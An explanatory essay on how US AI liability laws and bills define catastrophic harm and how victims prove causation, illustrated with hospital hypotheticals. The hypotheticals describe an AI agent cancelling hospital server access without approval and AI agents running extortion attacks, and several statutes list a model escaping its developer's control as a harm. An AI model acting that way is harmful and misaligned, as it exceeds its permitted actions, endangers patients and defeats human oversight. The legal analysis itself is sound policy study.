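# Defining catastrophic harm in AI liability law and proving which model caused it

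## What must a victim prove, and what does a list of catastrophic harms change?

Tort law is the branch of civil law that lets people recover money from whoever is legally responsible for harm they have suffered. Its rules are mostly general and apply to an accident involving an AI system much as they apply to a car crash or a botched operation. In the last few years, though, American legislators and advocacy groups have drafted AI laws that treat very large accidents differently from ordinary ones. They do this with a harm class, a category of damage defined by statute that triggers liability, immunity or a regulatory duty. Most harm classes begin at a threshold, such as a hundred deaths or a billion dollars of damage. The effect of a harm class depends on what victims would have to prove without one.

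Suppose a company (the developer) trains a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and sells access to it. An IT contractor (the deployer) uses the model to build an agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little human supervision, and sets it to maintain the computers of eleven large hospitals. One night, while trying to repair a failed software update, the agent cancels the passwords on the servers that hold medication records and carry alarms from the wards. The hospitals work from paper for nineteen hours. Sixty patients die in that time, when about twenty normally would. The families could sue the hospitals and the contractor, and probably would, but it is harder to say what they could recover from the developer.

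### The elements of negligence

The default claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. To win, the families would have to prove all five elements: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, cause in fact, proximate cause and damage.

Duty is probably the easiest element for these families to prove. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) states that software developers typically have a duty to build reliable software and a duty to give users adequate instructions for relying on it. The patients never used the model, but everyone also has a general duty to take reasonable care towards people their conduct puts at risk of physical harm. The hospitals would have more trouble if they sued for lost revenue, because courts are reluctant to recognise a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. In English law such a duty requires a "special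 relationship", usually a contract, according to Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that American courts should widen the duty to cover economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would.

To prove breach, the families have to name something that a reasonably careful developer would have done and this one did not. American courts often reason with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden B is less than the probability of harm P times the size of the loss L, or B < P × L. Suppose the missing precaution is a check that makes the model wait for a person's approval before it cancels access to clinical systems. The check would cost $3 million a year and cut the yearly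 chance of a disaster like this one from 1% to 0.2%. If the loss is valued at $600 million, the check saves an average of 0.008 × $600 million, or $4.8 million, a year, so the developer was negligent to leave it out but would not have been if it cost $5 million a year.

Nobody will have such clear numbers. Herbosch notes that no single measure captures how well an AI system performs, that further training brings diminishing gains, and that a developer is not negligent merely because a competitor's system does better. But the families may have an easier way to prove negligence. An article in Lawfare explains that courts often treat violating a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent that sort of harm, and that they give considerable weight to a breach of industry standards. According to Herbosch, the contractor's responsibility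 grows with what it knew about the agent's limits, and if nobody could realistically supervise the agent, the question becomes whether it was reasonable to use one at all.

Cause in fact means that the patients would not have died but for the breach. The test, as Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence* sets it out, is whether the harm would still have happened if the defendant had acted as a reasonable person would have. The families must therefore show that the passwords would have stayed intact that night if the model had included the missing check, not if there had been no model at all. Herbosch points out that this is awkward, since even a well-made agent sometimes errs. The contractor can similarly argue that, without the agent, a human administrator would have repaired the update and might also have locked people out of the servers. In limited circumstances,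 an American court will accept proof that the breach was a "substantial factor" in the harm. English courts have a comparable alternative in "material contribution", which the claimant must still show on the balance of probabilities, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains.

Proximate cause is the legal limit on which of those consequences the developer must answer for. The harm usually has to fall within the risks that made the conduct careless. Some scholars think AI undermines this element because nobody can predict what a model will do. Herbosch disagrees, because only the category of harm needs to be foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. That seems right for the hospitals. The developer could not have foreseen this command on this night, but it could have foreseen that an agent with administrator's rights might lock people out of a system. The UK Jurisdiction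 Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, takes a similar view. Its non-binding statement on English law, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, describes liability for a system's autonomous acts as "highly likely" unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

Damage is easy to prove when people have died. It matters more in the hospitals' own suit, if they bring one, because a claimant's share of the fault reduces the award. The taskforce gives the example of a user who fails to step in when errors first appear. If a night manager saw the first lockouts and waited two hours, the hospitals would lose part of their damages. The patients did nothing wrong, so this rule would not reduce their families' awards.

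### Claims without proof of carelessness

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of negligence. The form most relevant to frontier models is the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities. Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) describes it as covering unusual activities that carry a high risk of harm even when people take reasonable care. Blasting is the standard example. If a court applied the doctrine to training and releasing frontier models, the families would not need to argue about the missing check, because the developer would be liable even if its testing had been faultless. The families would still have to prove that the model caused the deaths.

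Product liability makes a commercial seller responsible for injuries caused by a defective product. The claimant must show that the defendant was in the business of selling such products and sold this one, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect actually and proximately caused an injury. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* presents this as a leading example of strict liability. Liability is strict for a manufacturing defect, where one unit departs from its intended design. But a model that cancels the wrong passwords is more likely to have a design defect, for which many American courts require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Herbosch observes that this comes close to a negligence inquiry, and that an occasional wrong output does not by itself make an agent defective. The developer could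 also argue that it sold a service rather than a product, though Herbosch expects courts to reject that argument. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would settle the question by declaring frontier models to be products and their developers to be manufacturers.

### More likely than not

Whichever claim the families choose, the civil standard of proof is "more likely than not", a probability above one half. Herbosch contrasts this with some legal systems where the standard approaches ninety percent. The American and English standard is easier for victims to meet, but the result is normally all or nothing. In the hospital case, sixty patients died when twenty deaths would be expected, so the outage probably killed forty. If those figures were the only evidence and a court accepted them, the chance that the outage killed any particular patient would be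 40 in 60, or 67%. All sixty families could meet the standard, including the twenty or so whose relatives would have died that night anyway. If thirty-five deaths had been expected, the chance would fall to 25 in 60, or 42%, and no family could meet the standard, even though the outage had killed twenty-five people. Medical records would usually help identify which patients the outage killed, but seldom perfectly.

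Courts generally apply the standard to each element separately. Jurors who think each of three elements is 70% likely may find for the families, even though the chance that all three are true is only about 34% if they are independent. How the law divides causation can therefore affect the outcome, and in an AI case causation divides into three questions.

The first question is attribution, meaning which model took part in the event and who ran it. The contractor's logs should show which model cancelled the passwords, but an agent can pass parts of a task to other companies' models, and logs can be incomplete or missing. The second question is cause in fact, meaning whether the model, or the developer's breach, made any difference to the outcome. Answering it requires experiments, statistics or expert opinion about what would have happened that night without the model or the breach. The third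 question is whether the law should hold the developer responsible. Logs can't settle this because it is a judgment about how far responsibility extends.

These questions can have different answers. Investigators might prove beyond doubt that the developer's model issued the command, but the developer might show that the failed update had already corrupted the servers, so the patients would have died anyway. Or the patients might have died because of the command, but a criminal had taken control of the agent, and the dispute is then over whether the crime relieves the developer of liability. The opacity of AI systems makes all of this harder to prove. Meghan Higgins of Pinsent Masons, commenting on the taskforce's draft, expected this to be particularly difficult where several companies had developed and trained the system.

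### What a harm class does to the claim

Defining a class of harm can give victims a way to claim damages. The clearest example is Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a template for state legislatures. It would declare the development and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable for "catastrophic harm", which covers a hundred deaths but also significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Sixty deaths are too few, so the families would have to rely on the infrastructure clause. If that worked, they would not have to prove that the developer breached a duty of care. The developer could not argue in its defense that the model had acted unexpectedly, or pass on the damages through a contract with the contractor. The contractor would not be liable under the Act, but could still be sued for negligence.

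The Future of Life Institute (2026) defends this in a one-page summary by saying that "Victims can't prove what they can't see", since a few companies hold the records of design, training and safety choices. That is a good argument for dropping the need to prove breach, but it is less helpful on causation. The bill still requires victims to prove causation, and they may need some of the same records to do it.

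Defining a class of harm can also remove a victim's claim. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill better known as SB 3444, a developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before release, would be liable for "critical harms" only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness means, roughly, consciously ignoring a serious risk. A developer that met these conditions but merely failed to take reasonable care would be immune. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls immunity in return for precautions the "carrot", in contrast to the "stick" of ordinary tort claims and the "net" of compensation funds that pay regardless of fault.

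Under this bargain, a developer can owe less for a worse disaster. Critical harm begins at a hundred people dead or seriously injured, or a billion dollars of property damage, so a negligence claim that survives with ninety-nine victims may disappear with a hundred. SB 3444 covers harm that a frontier model "caused or materially enabled". Such loose causal wording would help victims in a statute that creates liability, but SB 3444 grants immunity, so the wording helps the developer by extending that immunity to more deaths. OpenAI supported the bill, according to a Wired report quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). Experts told Fortune (2026) that it was a markedly weak approach to corporate liability and unlikely to pass. The Senate sent it back to its Assignments committee in May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026), and it has not become law.

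The remaining use of a harm class is to trigger a regulatory duty. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and assess catastrophic risks, and it backs these duties with civil penalties, as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) summarises. The law pays the families nothing, but it could help them indirectly. If the developer had promised in its published framework to require human approval for dangerous commands, and had then shipped the model without it, the families' lawyers could readily argue breach. Unlike liability, a regulatory duty can also apply before anybody is hurt. As introduced in July 2026, the federal bill described in Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) would count loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody was injured.

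### Why list harms at all?

The best argument for a list is that it gives developers notice of which harms carry special consequences, so they can test for them. SB 3444 calls for a protocol that describes how the developer assesses the risk of critical harm. A list also limits the reach of an unusual rule. Legislators who would never accept strict liability for every wrong invoice or bad summary may accept it for a hundred deaths. The Future of Life Institute's bill narrows liability further by exempting deployers, end users and universities.

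The institute's bill finds that no victim or deployer could absorb or insure against harm on this scale. That is a reason to move the loss to developers, but it doesn't show that developers can insure against it. Defining the harm makes the risk easier for an insurer to price, but the insurer also wants to know the most it could have to pay. A threshold sets only where liability starts, and the bill puts no ceiling on damages.

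Any fixed list, however, is rigid. Drafters cannot foresee every kind of accident, and small choices of wording leave gaps. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that SB 53 counts deaths, injuries and damage in a single incident. If the agent had caused four outages over a year, with fifteen deaths in each, no single incident would reach the threshold. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that a federal draft omits the single-incident requirement. How much a gap harms victims depends on what the class is for. Those who fall outside the institute's bill keep their ordinary claims, because the bill expressly preserves them, while falling outside SB 3444 would leave victims better off.

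The specific numbers have little basis. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the threshold in SB 53 as more than 100 deaths, but the law signed in September set it at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. In Illinois, SB 3444 used 100 and a rival bill used 50. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and the law contains many of them, including speed limits. But a threshold in a liability statute also makes each family's claim depend on proof about strangers. A family can show beyond doubt that the outage killed its own relative and still lose because the total is too low. Suppose a statute created liability only above fifty deaths. The hospital families would have a claim if the court counted everyone who died that night, but not if it counted only the forty whom the outage killed.

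## How do laws and bills define catastrophic AI harm?

Most American definitions of catastrophic AI harm set a threshold, list a few mechanisms by which the harm must occur, use causal wording to tie it to the model, and add exclusions. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that all the US bills cover cyberattacks, serious crimes with minimal human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most also cover loss of control over a model. The European Union also includes societal risks such as large-scale manipulation.

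The state laws' definitions are especially similar. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, calls those two laws' definitions identical, and Future of Privacy Forum groups Illinois's SB 315 with them. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill that the AI company Anthropic drafted for Congress also has thresholds that mirror California's. The legal consequences vary far more than the definitions. Most of these laws and bills impose a duty to publish, report or take precautions, and give victims no new right to damages.

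| Text and status | Threshold, and period for adding up harm | Mechanisms and exclusions | Causal wording | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties", with no number; for some mechanisms, alternatively $500 million of damage. A series of cyberattacks counts together | Mass-casualty weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crime-like conduct with limited human oversight; comparable grave harms. Excludes publicly accessible information, and other software to whose harmful ability the model did not materially contribute | "Caused or materially enabled" | Duty of reasonable care, shutdown capability, audits; the attorney general could seek penalties and damages |
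| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident | Expert-level help with mass-casualty weapons; cyberattacks or crime-like conduct without meaningful human intervention; evading control. Excludes public information, lawful federal activity, and harm done with other software if the model did not materially contribute | Foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activity will "materially contribute" | Published safety framework, transparency and incident reports; up to $1 million per violation |
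| New York RAISE Act, as amended (signed December 2025) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Similar duties, plus registration; up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 (signed July 2026) | Largely as SB 53, including the single incident | Largely as SB 53 | Largely as SB 53 | Similar duties, plus independent audits; up to $3 million for later violations |
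| Illinois SB 3444 (back in committee since May 2026) | 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion of property damage; no period given | Mass-casualty weapons; crime-like conduct with no meaningful human intervention. No exclusions | "Caused or materially enabled" | Immunity for qualifying developers unless they acted intentionally or recklessly |
| ARCH Act (model bill, July 2026) | 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or over $1 billion of property damage. Deaths, injuries and damage can accumulate over 12 months | Any mechanism; no list of excluded harms | "Caused by" | Strict liability to victims; civil penalties |
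| Great American AI Act (discussion draft, June 2026) | Largely as SB 53, without the single-incident limit | Largely as SB 53 | Largely as SB 53 | Safety framework, reports, licensed auditors; up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Anthropic's draft bill (leaked October 2026) | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; a model escaping its developer's control | Foreseeable and imminent risk | A federal court may block the model's release or use |

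### Did SB 1047 limit liability to harm above 500 million dollars?

Much of this vocabulary was already in SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and the legislature passed it in August. It defined four kinds of "critical harm". The first was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that led to mass casualties. The second was damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them. The third was conduct by a model with limited human oversight that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person had done it. The fourth was any other grave harm of comparable severity. The 500-million-dollar figure applied only to the second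 and third, as an alternative to mass casualties. The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass".

Criminal law doesn't apply to models, so the drafters based the crime test on whether the same conduct would be a crime if a person did it. Many crimes depend on intent, though, and the bill didn't specify what intent a court should attribute to that hypothetical person. SB 3444 copies the test and doesn't specify the intent either.

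Commentators disagreed about what the threshold did. Some thought a developer could be sued only if its model had done more than $500 million of damage or the developer had broken one of the specific rules on transparency and accountability. Others thought a single death could be enough if the developer had failed to take reasonable care.

The text supports the second group on the size of the harm. Its remedies section let the attorney general seek a civil penalty for any violation that caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. It set no minimum death toll or dollar amount. The attorney general could also seek injunctions, money damages and punitive damages for a violation of the chapter, again with no 500-million-dollar minimum.

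But the state could sue only if there was a violation, and the main safety duties concerned critical harm. A developer had to take reasonable care to implement safeguards against such harm and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. The threshold for critical harm therefore described the danger a developer had to guard against, and the state could sue even if harm on that scale had not occurred.

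Suppose a developer promised in its safety protocol to stop its model from attacking power grids, then released the model without that safeguard. If the model shut down one substation and a patient on a home ventilator died, the attorney general could have sued over that one death, because the developer had violated its duty to implement the protocol and the violation had killed someone. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, or 30% for a later violation. If that computing power cost $200 million, the maximums would be $20 million and $60 million. The state would have had a much harder case over an ordinary self-driving car crash, an example one commentator used, because it would have had to show that a precaution the bill required against catastrophe would also have prevented the crash.

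The bill expressly preserved existing rights and remedies, including victims' ordinary claims, and its duties would have applied in addition to those under other law. It gave victims no new claim, since only the attorney general could have sued a developer for breaking the safety rules. Penalties would have gone to a state enforcement fund, but the section on remedies didn't specify who would receive any damages.

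### From critical harm to catastrophic risk

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings. This objection concerned which models the bill covered, so it does little to explain why the definition of harm changed afterwards.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and replaced SB 1047's central term, "critical harm", with "catastrophic risk". SB 1047 also largely regulated risk, but it imposed a duty of care, whereas SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The state can enforce that requirement without proving that a model caused any harm. The penalties are also much smaller. Gluck puts the maximum at $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a harmful first violation involving a newly trained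 model could have cost more than $10 million, because the bill covered such models only if their computing cost exceeded $100 million.

Some changes from SB 1047 narrowed the definition and others broadened it. The property damage threshold doubled to $1 billion, the catch-all was removed, all the harm must come from a single incident, and help with a weapon must be "expert-level", which Gluck considers a relatively high standard. But a cyberattack no longer has to hit critical infrastructure, and a model evading its developer's or user's control now counts as a separate mechanism of harm. A fixed number of casualties also replaced SB 1047's open-ended "mass casualties".

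SB 53 also excludes losses in the value of equity from property damage. This matters because a frightening incident could easily cut a company's market value by a billion dollars without damaging anything else. Like SB 1047, SB 53 doesn't require developers to plan for harm from information that is available elsewhere. SB 1047's exclusion covered information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found without such a model, while SB 53's covers information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form.

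The causal wording also loosened. SB 53 refers to activity that will "materially contribute" to the harm. New York's legislature originally passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's actions to be a "substantial factor" in it. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed both phrases and replaced the definition with California's. The stricter phrases resemble the causation tests that courts apply after an accident, and they are poorly suited to a law about planning. Read literally, "probable consequence" would let a developer ignore a 2% chance that its model helps someone start a pandemic, because an outcome with a 2% chance is not probable in the ordinary sense.

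Industry pressure partly explains this wording. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes a document attributed to Anthropic that favoured "focusing on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". Under this approach, the state would hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes and leave them to work out the precautions, so a definition of harm would mainly serve to trigger liability. California did almost the opposite with SB 53. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry and traded away safety and liability provisions. The remaining duties were easier for large companies to accept. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already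 followed.

I suspect the milder consequences also made the looser causal wording acceptable.

Developers have little reason to oppose a broad definition if they only have to describe a risk, but they would dispute its exact wording if they had to pay for the harm.

Much of the remaining similarity comes from states copying one another. Hochul's amendments brought New York's law closer to California's, and Illinois then adopted largely the same definition in SB 315. With each new statute, the figures of 50 people and a billion dollars look more like a settled standard. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the New York and Illinois laws both take effect at the start of 2027. Illinois went further on enforcement. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier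 developers, beginning in 2028.

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models' actions, and any critical harms that resulted, could be "accurately and reliably attributed to them". That requirement, which bears directly on proof, was lost in this process. Gluck lists ten subjects that an SB 53 framework must cover, including cybersecurity, internal governance and incident response, but not attribution.

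Neither New York's law nor California's SB 53 gives private parties a right to sue, so victims must rely on ordinary tort law. A developer whose model killed two hundred people in California would owe no penalty under SB 53 if it had published its framework, followed it and reported the incident on time. Developers must also report some incidents that fall below the thresholds for catastrophic harm, such as when they lose control of a model and one person is killed or injured as a result.

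### Definitions that decide who pays

Two texts from 2026 attach liability rules to the definition, with opposite effects. SB 3444, the Illinois bill that would have protected developers from negligence claims, used the older phrase "critical harm" and SB 1047's causal wording, "caused or materially enabled". It dropped SB 1047's exclusions and catch-all. It also extended the crime test to offences that require only negligence, whereas SB 1047 had required at least gross negligence. The broader crime test and the loose causal wording would both have widened developers' immunity.

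The conditions for this protection were fairly easy to meet. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a developer with a substantially similar safety protocol could qualify by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety and security requirements, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation. It could skip the publication requirements if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks from a model it had already evaluated in a similar way. That exception depends heavily on the developer's own judgment, which is most likely to be wrong when the developer expects a new model to be like earlier ones.

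The ARCH Act, the model bill from the Future of Life Institute, uses its definition to create liability. The definition doesn't list mechanisms, so it doesn't matter whether the harm came through a weapon, a cyberattack or a badly designed medical tool. The harm also doesn't have to come from a single incident. Deaths and injuries count together if one developer's models cause them within any twelve months, so a developer whose models killed ten people a month would cross the threshold in the tenth month. Disruption of critical infrastructure must be "significant", but the definition sets no minimum for casualties or financial loss.

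The drafting is rougher than California's. The bill defines a frontier model partly as one capable of causing harm of the listed kind and size, so the definition of harm also helps determine which models the law covers. A developer could therefore argue that its model was never capable of causing a catastrophe, though this would be hard to argue after one had happened. The infrastructure clause refers to the disruption of "any model or asset", where "model" appears to be a mistake for "system". The property clause adds up damage over twelve months without repeating the requirement that a single developer's models be responsible. A state legislature would probably want to fix these problems before passing the bill.

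### The federal drafts

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk follows the state laws but omits their single-incident limit. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the bill's duties would apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, and that large developers would need a licensed auditor to review them every six months. Fines could reach $1 million for each day a violation continues. The forum thinks this may be less severe than the state laws, which don't clearly impose such a daily cap.

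The draft would also have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It exempted laws of general applicability, so ordinary negligence and product liability claims would probably have survived. The bar would more likely have applied to a state version of the ARCH Act, because that act declares developing frontier models to be an abnormally dangerous activity.

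Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July, but it has not become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the revised bill would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place, but sets no binding federal safety standards. The article also describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. As Transformer describes it, that liability depends on what the model did and to whom, not on how many people died.

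### Anthropic's leaked draft

Politico published Anthropic's draft on October 16, 2026. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk was expected, since Anthropic (2026) had recommended one in line with SB 53 in its Advanced AI Framework in June. The draft also included unexpected limits on the federal government's power to block models. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk above the threshold through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

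Critics objected first to the thresholds. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) remarked that 49 deaths and $999 million of damage apparently weren't a problem. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the threshold came directly from California law and neither absolved companies of liability nor restricted the government's other tools. He conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, and argues that the thresholds had always been a political compromise, had been too high from the start, and that recent incidents had shifted power towards people who wanted them lower.

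Cimino was right about where the numbers came from, but California uses them for a different purpose. SB 53 uses them to decide which risks a developer must write about, and a developer loses nothing by including a smaller risk. Anthropic's draft uses them to decide whether a court may stop a model. The government would have to prove a forecast, and no evidence could reliably show that a future accident would kill 51 people rather than 45. The word "imminent" may be an even greater obstacle. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous from the day of its release, but the risk may not look imminent until someone starts using the model to make one.

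The procedure would add to the difficulty. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that the court would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that nothing told the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. His objection seems slightly overstated, since the government would already have had to show an imminent catastrophe, but it is still odd to spell out only the harms of blocking the model.

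Cimino defends the court's role as a guard against abuse and compares it to emergency powers over workplace hazards and dangerous chemicals. Mowshowitz rejects the comparison because a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo, and because even in workplace safety the government can obtain a temporary order without first notifying the employer. Mowshowitz would have the government take the model down first and argue in court afterwards. That would be safer if the government's fears were justified, but it would also give officials a powerful threat against companies they disliked. Mowshowitz acknowledges this danger but thinks a formal power open to quick challenge would be better than the improvised pressure the government already uses.

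The threshold seems to leave liability for damages unchanged. Cimino says that the draft preserves state common law on liability, so victims could still sue for negligence after a disaster of any size. This makes it very different from SB 3444. But Hashim reports that the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concludes that it would probably make a suspension order harder to get than it is under existing law.

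Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough", but did not promise to change the threshold. In December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had not read the text, said that some congressional offices had asked for it and that the team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

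## Which harms does each wording catch, and which does it miss?

These definitions are easiest to compare when applied to the same facts. In this hypothetical, an extortion gang uses AI agents to attack twelve hospitals in one state over three months. The gang picks the hospitals and collects the ransoms. The agents break into each network, spread through it and lock the medical records, without anyone approving the steps. Each attack kills five people, seriously injures twenty-five and does about $58 million of damage, for a total of 60 deaths, 300 serious injuries and $700 million of damage. Eight attacks use a model from one developer, Alder, and four use a model from its rival, Birch. The attacks using Alder's model account for 40 deaths, 200 serious injuries and $467 million of damage, and those using Birch's account for 20 deaths, 100 serious injuries and $233 million. The hypothetical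 also includes the optimistic assumption that investigators have proved all of this.

### One campaign under four texts

SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would probably have covered the campaign. It counted a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure together, so it would not have mattered that the attacks took three months. It also covered models that only gave precise instructions, so the gang's role would not have mattered either. The $500 million damage threshold would have been a problem, because the definition covered harm from "a covered model" and neither developer's share of the damage reaches that amount alone. The state would have relied instead on "mass casualties", a term with no set number that surely describes Alder's 240 dead and injured, and probably Birch's 120.

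It is unclear whether SB 53 covers the campaign. Its threshold is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured in a single incident, and each attack has only thirty casualties. If the whole campaign counts as one incident, it passes the threshold seven times over. The state could argue that it does, because one gang carried out the attacks under one plan, but the bill's history gives the developers a good reply. In July 2025, the draft covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Legislators later cut everything after "incident", and a court might infer that they meant to exclude campaigns.

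The gang's involvement is another obstacle to covering the campaign under the law. The July draft covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", however closely people directed it. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Choosing the targets and taking the money might be enough oversight to exclude the campaign. If so, the developers would probably not even have to report it.

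Illinois's SB 3444 gives no period for adding up harm, and each developer's casualties exceed 100, so the casualty threshold is less of a problem. The bill doesn't list cyberattacks, but locking hospital records for ransom would be a crime if a person did it. The dispute is again about the gang's role, because the bill requires "no meaningful human intervention". Here, though, a finding that the agents worked alone would help the developer, which would be immune from negligence claims if it met the bill's conditions. Alder would therefore want to prove that its model attacked eight hospitals without the gang's supervision. If the gang did supervise the agents, the families could sue as usual.

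The campaign meets none of the numerical thresholds in the ARCH Act, which start at 100 deaths, 500 injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage. But the Future of Life Institute's bill also covers "significant disruption of critical infrastructure", without a numerical threshold. Critical infrastructure includes assets whose disruption would have a debilitating impact on public health in the state. The families' claims would depend on whether the attacks were disruptive enough, which would be easier to show for Alder's eight hospitals than for Birch's four. The bill doesn't clearly allow a court to add the two together. Its joint liability applies within a "chain of development", such as the maker of a base model and a company that fine-tuned it, but Alder and Birch built their models separately.

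The table below changes one fact at a time.

| Text | Campaign as described | Same toll in one night | Gang approves every step | No gang: agents botch software updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered | Perhaps, as a comparable grave harm |
| SB 53 | Doubtful | Covered, unless choosing targets counts as oversight | Not covered | Not covered |
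| SB 3444 | Immunity, unless choosing targets counts as intervention | Same | No immunity | Immunity only if a person's similar mistake would be a crime |
| ARCH Act | Covered only through the infrastructure clause | Same | Same | Same |

### Outcomes or mechanisms

The botched updates show the main weakness of a mechanism list. An agent that breaks a hospital's computers while trying to repair them does none of the things SB 53 lists. Even if sixty people died in one night, more than the threshold requires, the definition wouldn't apply. The ARCH Act lists outcomes instead, so the cause of the disruption doesn't matter.

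Mechanism lists are more useful before an accident, because a developer can test whether its model helps people culture a virus but can't test whether it will kill a hundred people. They also keep ordinary product accidents out of a law meant for catastrophes.

A mechanism list doesn't need a threshold. Mackenzie Arnold, in a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, proposed strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, with no minimum toll. This would cover the gang's first attack but not the botched updates, which weren't attacks. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) goes further and would make developers of covered models strictly liable for injuries in general, except in defamation cases. That leaves no gap between listed harms, but it gives up a list's main political advantage, which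 is to confine an unusual rule to rare disasters.

### One incident or twelve months

A single-incident rule suits an explosion better than a campaign of small attacks. It may therefore miss the kind of harm that AI makes easier, since agents can repeat a small attack many times with little effort. California dropped the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct", which was a reasonable compromise because it would have combined the harm from attacks that shared a plan without adding up unrelated accidents.

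The ARCH Act's twelve-month total adds up unrelated accidents, which makes liability depend on how many people use a model. Suppose 200 million people take health advice from a model, and each year one in a million dies because of a wrong answer. The developer would be strictly liable for 200 deaths, even if the model's good answers had saved more people. A model ten times as dangerous with five million users would cause fifty deaths and stay below the threshold. Supporters could fairly reply that 200 deaths are no less serious for being scattered, but it is still hard to see why only the victims of the more dangerous model should have to prove negligence.

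The total also counts only one developer's models. If the hospital campaign had killed 120 people in the same proportions, Alder would be responsible for 80 deaths and Birch for 40. Neither total would reach 100 unless a court treated the campaign as a single event and combined the deaths from both models.

### Caused, enabled or contributed

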